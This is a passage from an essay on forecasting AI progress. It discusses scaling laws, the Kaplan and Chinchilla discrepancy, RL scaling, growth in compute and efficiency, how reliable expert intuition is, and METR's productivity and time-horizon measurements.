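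Instabilities were harder to study, because they mostly appeared in runs too expensive to repeat. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of the known failures in small models by raising the learning rate. In one, the attention scores grow out of control, and in the other the model's output scores do. The remedies that engineers used on large models also worked on the small ones, QK-norm for the attention scores and a small penalty called z-loss for the output scores. Marin also used z-loss, after its 8-billion-parameter model began to diverge late in training at very low learning rates.

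Moonshot AI built a similar remedy into its optimiser. According to its 2025 report on Kimi K2, when an attention score rises above a fixed limit, the training program shrinks the weights that produced it. The company trained the trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

Fitted formulas now exist for the settings themselves. One part of *Predictable Scale* is a scaling law for the best pre-training hyperparameters, which lets an engineer calculate a starting value instead of guessing it. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives some of the known rules from theory. For instance, if momentum (the share of the previous update carried into the next) is held fixed, the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, so four times as much text per update calls for twice the learning rate. If engineers tune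 the learning rate, batch size and momentum together, many combinations come out nearly as good as the best one, so a feel for the exact values is less important than it may seem.

Records of past experiments may be able to substitute for some experience. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2,600 records of experiments that used over 171,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They asked 13 language models to rank proposed changes by how well they would work. Giving a model relevant research knowledge could improve its ranking more than switching to another model or letting it reason for longer.

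Written rules help only people who follow them. QK-norm had been in print for well over a year when Marin launched its 32-billion-parameter run, but the team relied on its own experience instead of adopting it.

### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied experts with remarkably good snap judgements, spent several years comparing their views and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argues that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough that the signs visible now go along with what happens later, and when the person has had long practice in that environment with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters meet both conditions, as do nurses who spot infections in premature babies before the tests do, but stock pickers and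 long-range political forecasters do not. Confidence doesn't show that an intuition is reliable, because people who have met neither condition can feel just as sure.

Kahneman and Klein also stressed that the same person can have expertise at one task and none at a closely related one. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

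Day-to-day training work fits the conditions fairly well. Engineers see a drop in speed within minutes, the result of an ablation within hours or days, and the effect of a new data mix within weeks at most. Hugging Face thinks a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year, as we would expect if practice with feedback is what matters. The regularity is weaker at the frontier, where the largest run is one that nobody has done before. Hugging Face's team had trained half a dozen models before SmolLM3 and still says each run surprises them in a new way.

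The feedback is also incomplete, because an engineer who rolls back a run at the first worrying spikes never learns whether it would have recovered by itself. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a doctor who was admired for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. Similarly, if an engineer always intervenes early, every intervention will seem to have saved the run. Marin's spikes are informative partly because the team let them continue.

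People get far less practice at making five-year forecasts. Someone who had made one every year since 2015 could have checked only seven by now, and the systems have changed greatly over that time. An engineer running ablations can check seven predictions in a week.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting an experiment's result falls between monitoring a training run and forecasting a decade ahead. Results arrive in days or weeks, so researchers get plenty of practice, but the few studies of their predictions suggest they are not very good at it.

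Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 language-processing researchers to judge 45 pairs of competing ideas from the field's conference papers. For each pair, five of them said which idea had done better on a set of tests, without seeing the results. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about as good as flipping a coin. Even when Wen's team picked the best judge on each topic after the fact, accuracy reached only 60%. An AI model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 right, though a lead of seven is not huge with only 45 pairs.

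The individual judges agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Each judge's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The researchers therefore showed little shared sense of which ideas were good. However, they were judging other people's ideas from written summaries, at about nine minutes each, which is a poor substitute for working on an idea for a month.

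People who know an experiment well don't necessarily predict its results much better. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, including the one running the experiment, predicted the answers to its main questions in advance. Their predictions over six experiments were poor.

Choosing good experiments may be a more teachable skill than predicting a single result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal*. They gave 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, eight research tasks with 40 hours on one H100 chip. A separate AI wrote all the code, so the experts only had to decide what to try and interpret the results. AI models did the same tasks, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached equal scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert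 attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. So some of what researchers call taste is no longer limited to people who have trained models for years.

Unlike the models, the humans with the best attempts measured early on how much a result varied by chance alone, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Marin's and Hugging Face's retrospectives describe many signals that were hard to tell from noise, so this habit is probably a large part of what experience contributes.

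Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks for quick feedback, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When they removed that feedback on four tasks by hiding the scoring program from the model, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, but Kahneman and Klein would expect a drop.

### Feeling faster and being faster

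Forecasts in which AI accelerates AI research depend on how much AI speeds up experts' own work, which experts seem likely to know. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers recorded their screens, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

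Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier AI labs, predicted 38%.

The programmers got quick feedback on whether their code worked. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without, so nobody saw how long it would have taken the other way, and years of experience with a project could not teach them that.

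The tools in that trial were from early 2025, and the measured slowdown has not lasted. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because people who expected a lot from AI tended to drop out. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a gain of 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the programmer.

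People's own estimates are still far higher than these figures. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent felt three times as fast with AI and thought it had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Newer tools probably account for some of the difference. But respondents also estimated, in retrospect, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so the two results don't strictly conflict. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

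### Obstacles met and passed

A builder could fairly reply that people can learn something from training runs without having good five-year hunches. Insiders know how many things went wrong, how long each took to fix, and which were never fixed, while outsiders see only the finished model and a tidy paper. Someone who has watched a team get past twenty serious obstacles has a reason to expect it to get past the next one, and a reader of papers lacks that reason.

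Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the strength of that reason. It gives the chance of another success after a string of them, if the cases are alike and one starts with no opinion about the success rate. After twenty successes in twenty attempts, the chance of getting past the next obstacle is 21/22, or about 95%, and the chance of getting past the next ten in a row is 21/31, or about 68%. So a good record is strong evidence about the next model and weaker evidence about one several generations away. The record helps predict the direction of progress, and the repair times give some indication of its speed over the next year or so, but twenty fixed bugs don't help predict how capable a model will be once the obstacles are out of the way.

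The record probably also overstates engineers' skill, because teams whose runs failed seldom give interviews about them, and the engineers who become executives are mostly people whose runs worked. The record is also useful only for predicting similar cases. Having fixed a spike, a bad seed and a broken machine may be good evidence that an engineer can handle the next spike.

The GPT-4.5 team described a different kind of obstacle. Lockwood quotes them as saying that compute held them back until about GPT-4, but that for GPT-4.5 the constraint was, in some respects, data. They expected to overcome it by combining many small gains, of 10% or 20% each, in how much a model learns from the same text. One of them thought it "a little foolish" to predict walls without a reason. That may well be right, but their long experience of overcoming obstacles was mostly with bugs and failing machines, and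 engineers can't fix a shortage of good text quickly.

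## How recipes and data change the curve

Mistakes in how a lab sets up its small runs can distort its scaling curve. The best-documented case is the disagreement between Kaplan's team at OpenAI and Hoffmann's team at DeepMind about how large a model to train with a given amount of compute.

### Two answers to one question

In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of training text grows as C^0.27. Hoffmann's team concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a lab should double the text whenever it doubles the model size, which makes both exponents 0.5. With a hundred times more compute, a lab would build a model 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text under Kaplan's formula, or increase both tenfold under Hoffmann's.

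Suppose a lab in 2021 had about 5.9×10^23 operations for training, the amount Chinchilla later used. Kaplan's formula, in the version quoted in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), gives a model of about 820 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had about a twelfth as many parameters and was trained on about twelve times as much text. Under Hoffmann's loss formula, the 820-billion model's loss above the floor would be over 40% higher than Chinchilla's, and a run that divided its compute well between parameters and tokens could match the larger model with about a tenth of the compute. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the largest model in Hoffmann's fit had about 16 billion parameters.

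In practice, labs did not go quite that far. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025), was trained on about 300 billion tokens. But Porian's team says that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so the error cost labs money.

### Where the gap came from

Porian's team trained more than 900 models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They first copied the main features of Kaplan's set-up, then corrected one thing at a time and remeasured the exponent for model size after each correction.

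| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The replication's exponent starts well above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88, then adjusted it by calculation to account for a batch size that was too large for small models.

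The first correction is to how parameters and compute are counted. Kaplan's team left out a language model's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. That layer accounts for about 10% of the total for the larger models in the study but about 90% for the smallest. Leaving it out shrinks the small models' size and compute by the same factor, which pushes the exponent towards 1.

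Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same warm-up for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. The ideal training run for some small models was shorter than that, so they needed extra text just to complete the warm-up. This inflated the best amount of text at small compute budgets and made it seem to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian's team instead gave each model a warm-up of one token per parameter.

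Hoffmann's team had blamed the way Kaplan's schedule decayed, or gradually lowered, the learning rate later in training. The schedule stretched over 131 billion tokens, while the best runs at these budgets needed at most 10 billion, so the rate hardly fell. The suspicion was reasonable, but correcting the schedule barely changed the exponent.

The last correction was to the batch size. Kaplan's models read about half a million tokens before each update, so the best small runs lasted only a few hundred updates. Porian's team tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimiser's memory settings on small models. They then fitted rules for how batch size and learning rate should change with model size, and applied those rules to the larger models. The resulting law predicted an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the same training compute.

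Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, relied mostly on arithmetic. They used Hoffmann's loss formula to calculate what Kaplan's team would have seen if the formula were true. They simulated 20 models, from about 800 parameters to 1.6 billion, and left out the embedding table, the list of numbers that represents each token. The exponent came out at 0.74 with Hoffmann's original fit and 0.78 with Besiroglu's refit, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Their account differs from that of Porian's team partly because they set out to explain the adjusted figure of 0.73, while Porian's team began from the raw 0.88.

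Pearce and Song's calculation also explains much of the disagreement about how fast loss falls. They put Kaplan's exponent for loss at 0.057 and Hoffmann's, which applies to loss above the floor, at 0.155 to 0.178. When they use Kaplan's way of counting and smaller models, and leave the floor out of the formula, Hoffmann's curve gives an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

An outsider could find the counting error with the published formulas and some algebra, but finding the warm-up error took someone who thought to ask whether a small model had ever properly started training. Kaplan's team was skilled, but the error was easy to miss because its small runs didn't crash or look broken. They were only a little worse than they should have been, and the gap was largest at the smallest sizes.

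Porian's team also found that the uncorrected set-up gave almost the same curve of loss against compute as the fully corrected one. The poor settings made small models' losses too high, the missing layer made their compute look too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. A lab could have used the uncorrected curve to forecast loss fairly well and still built a model of the wrong size.

### Shifts and slopes

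A better recipe can shift a scaling curve down or make it steeper. After a shift, the new recipe needs a constant fraction of the old recipe's compute, say half, to reach any given loss. With a steeper slope, its advantage grows with compute. In the table below, the old recipe's loss above the floor is 0.4 at one unit of compute and falls with an exponent of 0.15. The shifted recipe needs half as much compute to reach the same loss, and the steeper one has an exponent of 0.18.

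| Compute | Old recipe | Shifted recipe | Steeper recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.361 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.175 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.076 |

At one unit of compute, the steeper recipe is no better than the old one. It overtakes the shifted recipe at 32 units, and at 10,000 units the old recipe would need about six times as much compute to match it. A lab that tested both ideas only on small models would choose the shifted recipe, even though the steeper one is better at large scale.

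Bad tuning of small runs can also make the slope look steeper. Suppose the engineers run the old recipe badly at the smallest size, so that its loss above the floor is 0.44 instead of 0.40, and run it properly at 100 units. A line through those two points has an exponent of 0.17 instead of 0.15. Extended to 10,000 units, it gives 0.091, which is too optimistic because the true value is 0.100, and reaching 0.091 would take nearly twice the compute. The forecast would be too pessimistic if the 100-unit run were the badly tuned one.

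Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested the effect of this kind of problem by adding errors to the parameter counts behind Hoffmann's results. The main conclusions held even with sizeable errors. Additive or systematic errors were the most harmful because they could tilt the flat trend in tokens per parameter. An additive error is a much larger share of a small model's parameter count than of a big model's, so it changes the slope of the trend line instead of just shifting it.

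### What optimisers, parametrisation and data do

In Porian's experiments, a shorter warm-up and better optimiser tuning each cut the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets, a large drop, but hardly changed it at the largest, so the curve became flatter. Learning-rate decay helped more as compute grew and seemed to make the loss fall faster, though it had little effect on the best way to divide the budget between model size and data.

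Parametrisation rules such as muP, which carry settings from small models to large ones, mainly keep results from different model sizes on one trend line. Porian's fitted rules for batch size and learning rate had the same effect. A formula with a loss floor extrapolated well from the tuned runs, and a 901-million-parameter model trained with more compute landed on the predicted trend. The same kind of formula extrapolated poorly from the badly tuned runs. Porian's team suggests that a predictable trend is a sign of good settings. The tuning took about a third more compute than a basic set of scaling runs, though the team thinks in hindsight that a fourteenth of that compute would have been enough.

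The evidence on data quality is weaker. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that one dataset favoured larger models, with a size exponent of 0.578, and attributed this to the data's higher quality. Porian's team used a dataset of the same name and got 0.518. They suspect that DeepSeek's models were trained on the same text more than once. Cleaner text may well change the best division of compute, but DeepSeek's result doesn't show that. The exponent also describes only how model size should grow with compute, so a filter could lower the loss at every budget without changing it.

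Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) measures the combined effect of changes to architecture, optimisation and data selection, which Meta made while rebuilding its pre-training over nine months. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the compute needed to reach a set level of performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick, the previous model, had needed. Meta did not say how much each change contributed. A comparison at one level of performance also doesn't show whether the gap would grow or shrink at larger budgets, so we can't tell how much of the gain is a shift in the curve.

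Gains like this make trend lines harder to interpret. Forecasters often multiply a model's compute by the efficiency of its recipe and call the result effective compute, so Meta's tenfold gain counts the same as ten times as many chips. On a chart of loss against compute, each new recipe starts a new, lower line. On a chart of loss against release date, these shifts together look like one steep line. Anyone who extends that steep line assumes that engineers will keep finding better recipes at about the same rate, an assumption the chart doesn't show.

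### Reinforcement learning has no settled line

Pre-training had a public scaling law before most companies spent heavily on it, but heavy spending on RL came before there was a comparable law. RL is harder to fit partly because an agent's average reward need not improve smoothly with scale. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) noted this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, so they measured an agent by the least compute that any model in a family would need to match its reward. The training data in RL also changes as the model improves, because the model learns from its own attempts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted accurate laws for Craftax, a game used for testing RL agents, but found that the best results for each amount of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training.

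For language models, the main public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. Their formula is

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

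R is the success rate after C units of RL compute, and R0 is the rate at the start. A is the rate the model approaches as compute grows without limit. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off.

Khatri's team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and closely predicted the rest, up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted up to 16,000 hours and successfully predicted up to 45,000. These are good forecasts, but they extend to two or three times the GPU-hours used for fitting, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered a 10,000-fold gap. They also predict the later part of a run from its beginning, rather than a large model's performance from small models.

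The recipe made a large difference to the ceiling, A. Computing the model's output scores at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one recipe, because the machines generating answers and the machines updating the model had been computing slightly different probabilities. Changing the rule that turns rewards into updates also raised the ceiling a lot. Other choices mostly affected how quickly the model reached it. Once Khatri's team had combined the best choices into one recipe, undoing any single one barely moved the ceiling, so the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the recipe.

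Some choices that look good early turn out worse later. Smaller batches and shorter answers both did better at low compute and then fell behind. Several recipes became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. The forecasts worked for the stable recipes, but a team can't be sure a recipe is stable without running it for a while.

The shape of the curve is also in doubt. Many researchers use a simpler log-linear law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its true ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and Cmid is 10. At 5, 10 and 20 units of compute it scores 33.3%, 40% and 46.7%, which form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. At 40 units the line gives 53.3% and the model scores 52%, a gap that is easy to dismiss as noise. At 640 units the line gives 80%, but the model scores 59%.

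Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report almost the same problem in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of RL on Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted very well up to step 200. After that, a model trained on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line, while one whose training set also included 5,000 coding problems levelled off, so the straight line overestimated its scores. A modest change to the data had changed which law fitted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning tests. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same RL data moved the performance of Qwen and Google's Gemma model in opposite directions.

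Pre-training also affects the RL curve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with little compute by training models on human chess games and then using RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. A model's pre-training loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of RL. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute also grew steadily with the logarithm of the amount of pre-training text, so longer pre-training made the RL curve higher and steeper. The same pattern held in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Shen's team used the log-linear law because their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling.

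Companies have published less. Meta's post shows log-linear gains on training problems as RL continued and smooth gains on tasks Muse Spark had not trained on. Amodei described the same pattern at Anthropic. A log-linear chart is good evidence that RL was still working over the range shown, but the example above shows that it is weak evidence about where the gains end.

### Ord's case that RL scales badly

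In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford accepted the straight lines but argued that they are too shallow to matter for long. He started from OpenAI's charts for its o1 model. Using 100 times as much compute to think about each question raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so the same gain took twice as many tenfold increases in compute through RL as through longer thinking. Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. He rounded up, as the slopes he read from the charts for o1 and its successor o3 imply between 4,000 and 7,500 times.

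Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates suggest that matching one such step takes 1,000 times longer thinking, so it would take about a million times more RL compute. Scaling RL had still added little to total compute, because companies started with almost no RL. If RL grows tenfold from 1% of pre-training compute, the total rises by only about a tenth. Once the two are equal, as xAI's charts suggested they were for Grok 4 in 2025, the next tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord concluded in November 2025 that RL might give another jump or two, after which it could no longer be scaled with small increases in total compute.

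The million is the least certain number in the argument, because it comes from multiplying uncertain conversion rates. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as longer thinking, instead of twice as many, the million would fall to about 32,000.

Ord, who wrote *How well does RL scale*, had linked RL's shallow slope to his estimate that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each operation as pre-training does. A commenter named Jacob replied under the essay that a constant disadvantage of this kind shifts the curve without changing its slope. To flatten the slope, RL would have to become less efficient as training went on. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit.

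The two then found a better explanation in DeepSeek's R1 model, whose answers grew longer as RL continued. If the length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, then 100 times the compute gives only 10 times the steps, which halves the slope. Jacob pointed out that labs could control the length of answers, and that spending more on good RL data should help too. He guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, not a million. So part of the slope that Ord attributed to RL itself may come from the recipes that companies used in 2024 and 2025.

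Another commenter objected that RL lets a model benefit from more thinking than it otherwise could, so comparing the two slopes misses the point of RL. Ord largely agreed but replied that the company must then pay for the extra thinking every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in response that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast and that the data on RL scaling is limited.

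Ord was probably right that RL would get expensive once it was no longer a small part of the total cost. His larger conclusion, that companies were losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, also assumed that pre-training had stalled. That assumption has not held up, since OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. If Shen's results carry over to large models, better pre-training would also steepen the RL curve that Ord was extrapolating.

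### Using a line and choosing one

Someone who has never trained a model can use any of these laws. Khatri's team published code for fitting its curve, and anyone who has A, B and Cmid can predict the score at twice the compute with a calculator. Knowing whether to trust those three numbers is harder. It depends on whether the recipe stays stable, whether the small runs had suitable settings and whether the next model will use the same data. A practised engineer can judge all of these better, but mostly for the next run or two, because after that the recipe will have changed.

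Skill in using a scaling curve can help very little when the curve is wrong. Engineers who followed Kaplan's formula in 2021 could have done every calculation correctly and still built a model several times too large. Inside knowledge would have helped more in Meta's case. An outsider with the right data could have fitted a good curve to the Llama 4 recipe, but it would have overstated the compute Muse Spark needed by a factor of more than ten. The outsider would have had to guess that Meta was about to find a better recipe. Engineers inside the company would also have been guessing, but they had seen the early ablations and so had much more to go on.

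## From lower loss to abilities and dates

Scaling curves predict loss for a given amount of compute. A forecast for 2029 also needs estimates of how much compute labs will have by then, how much effective compute better training recipes will add, and what a model with the resulting loss will be able to do. The evidence for each estimate is weaker than for the one before it.

### Growth in compute

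Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range: fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Many of the figures for individual models are outside estimates, because most companies no longer publish their own. But the trend covers a 10,000-fold increase, so misjudging one model's compute by a factor of two barely changes the estimated growth rate.

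Bigger budgets account for most of the growth in training compute. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured rate.

Costs can't rise like that for long. A run that costs $500 million today would cost about $6 billion in two years and $75 billion in four. The leading labs' compute has also been growing faster than the supply of chips, since the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI points out that this was possible because the labs started with a small share of the world's AI compute. Once their share is large, their growth will depend on total chip production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks speeding up production further would take dramatic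 economic changes.

Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have also grown longer, by about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also finds that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On the current trend, labs will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute will slow to about 3.6-fold unless labs add chips faster.

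Power and construction take longer to expand. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build. So most of the sites for the biggest runs of 2028 are already under construction, and an outsider can count them. Data is harder to count. The GPT-4.5 team already described it as a constraint, and to get around this, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data, including practice tasks for RL.

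Epoch expects the main trends to continue through 2030. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, three years would bring 16 times as much compute rather than 125 times.

### Gains from better recipes

Effective compute also depends on how efficient the training recipe is, which nobody can measure directly. Analysts usually pick a level of ability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and calculate how fast the compute needed fell. Anson Ho reviewed the results in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Including error bars, published estimates of the efficiency gain ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's own best guess was tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he warned that his guess might change from day to day.

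Other estimates seem to agree much better. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with an Epoch estimate and Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. All three imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gundlach's team worked backwards from the prices of running open models, not from training compute, and Amodei called his number a guess. By contrast, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a halving time of two months, based on the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

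Ho doubted that better algorithms could explain even his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold improvement each year would make DeepSeek-V3's recipe a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. He thought better training data accounted for much of the gain.

Some of the rest may come from improvements that help more at larger scale, like the steeper recipe in the earlier table. In one set of experiments, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extending the two lines to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, but no experiment went beyond 10^18, so that estimate relies on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

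If Ho is right about this, a forecaster can't project compute and efficiency separately, because part of the efficiency gain depends on compute growth and would shrink if that growth slowed.

### From loss to abilities

Fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency multiply effective compute by 15 each year. With Ho's tenfold efficiency gain, the factor is 50. If a lab starts at Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94 and Hoffmann's formula holds, with its floor of 1.69, the loss after three years would be about 1.76 at the slower rate and 1.73 at the faster one. The two cases differ by a factor of 37 in effective compute but by less than 2% in loss. The formula does not predict what the second model could do that the first could not, because Hoffmann's team fitted it only to loss.

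Because loss is an average, it can hide a big change in a rare skill. Suppose noticing a certain kind of gap in a proof matters for one token in 10,000. A model that used to give those tokens a probability of 5% and now gives them 95% has more or less acquired the skill, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0003. Marin's forecast for Delphi, one of the most accurate made public, was off by 0.2%. On a loss of about 2, that is an error of 0.004, more than ten times the drop from acquiring the skill.

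RL also adds abilities without any change in pre-training loss. On Epoch's index, which combines scores from many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. However, a single index can hide differences in particular skills. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable was ahead on software engineering.

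### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. In one of their examples, arithmetic, the smaller GPT-3 models got almost no sums right, and the score then rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If many abilities appear this way, loss curves are little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

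A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time scores 0.6% on the test. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 90% it scores 35%, so steady improvement per token produces a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. The team also produced sudden jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough measure.

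I think Schaeffer's team was right about many of the jumps, but this is of limited help to forecasters. A nearly correct sum is useless to someone who needs a correct one, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A smooth measure makes the jump predictable only if somebody has chosen that measure beforehand, tracked it across model sizes, and worked out what score would be good enough. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4's programming score, but it couldn't have done so for Hindsight Neglect, where GPT-4 reversed the trend seen in smaller models.

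Average scores over many tests rise fairly smoothly, but individual tasks can still flip from failure to success. The issue is now mostly that loss doesn't predict which tasks will flip next, rather than whether to call the flips "emergent". Most forecasters have responded by extending a trend in ability itself, without using loss.

### Measuring ability in hours

The trend they use most is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful attempts' times as the task's length.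 The model tries each task six times.

Next, METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success. For a task that takes a human t hours, the formula is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. From the same curve, METR (2026) calculates the 80% horizon as h·(1/4)^(1/β). Two models can therefore share a 50% horizon and differ a lot in reliability. If h is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours when β is 1 and only half an hour when β is 0.5.

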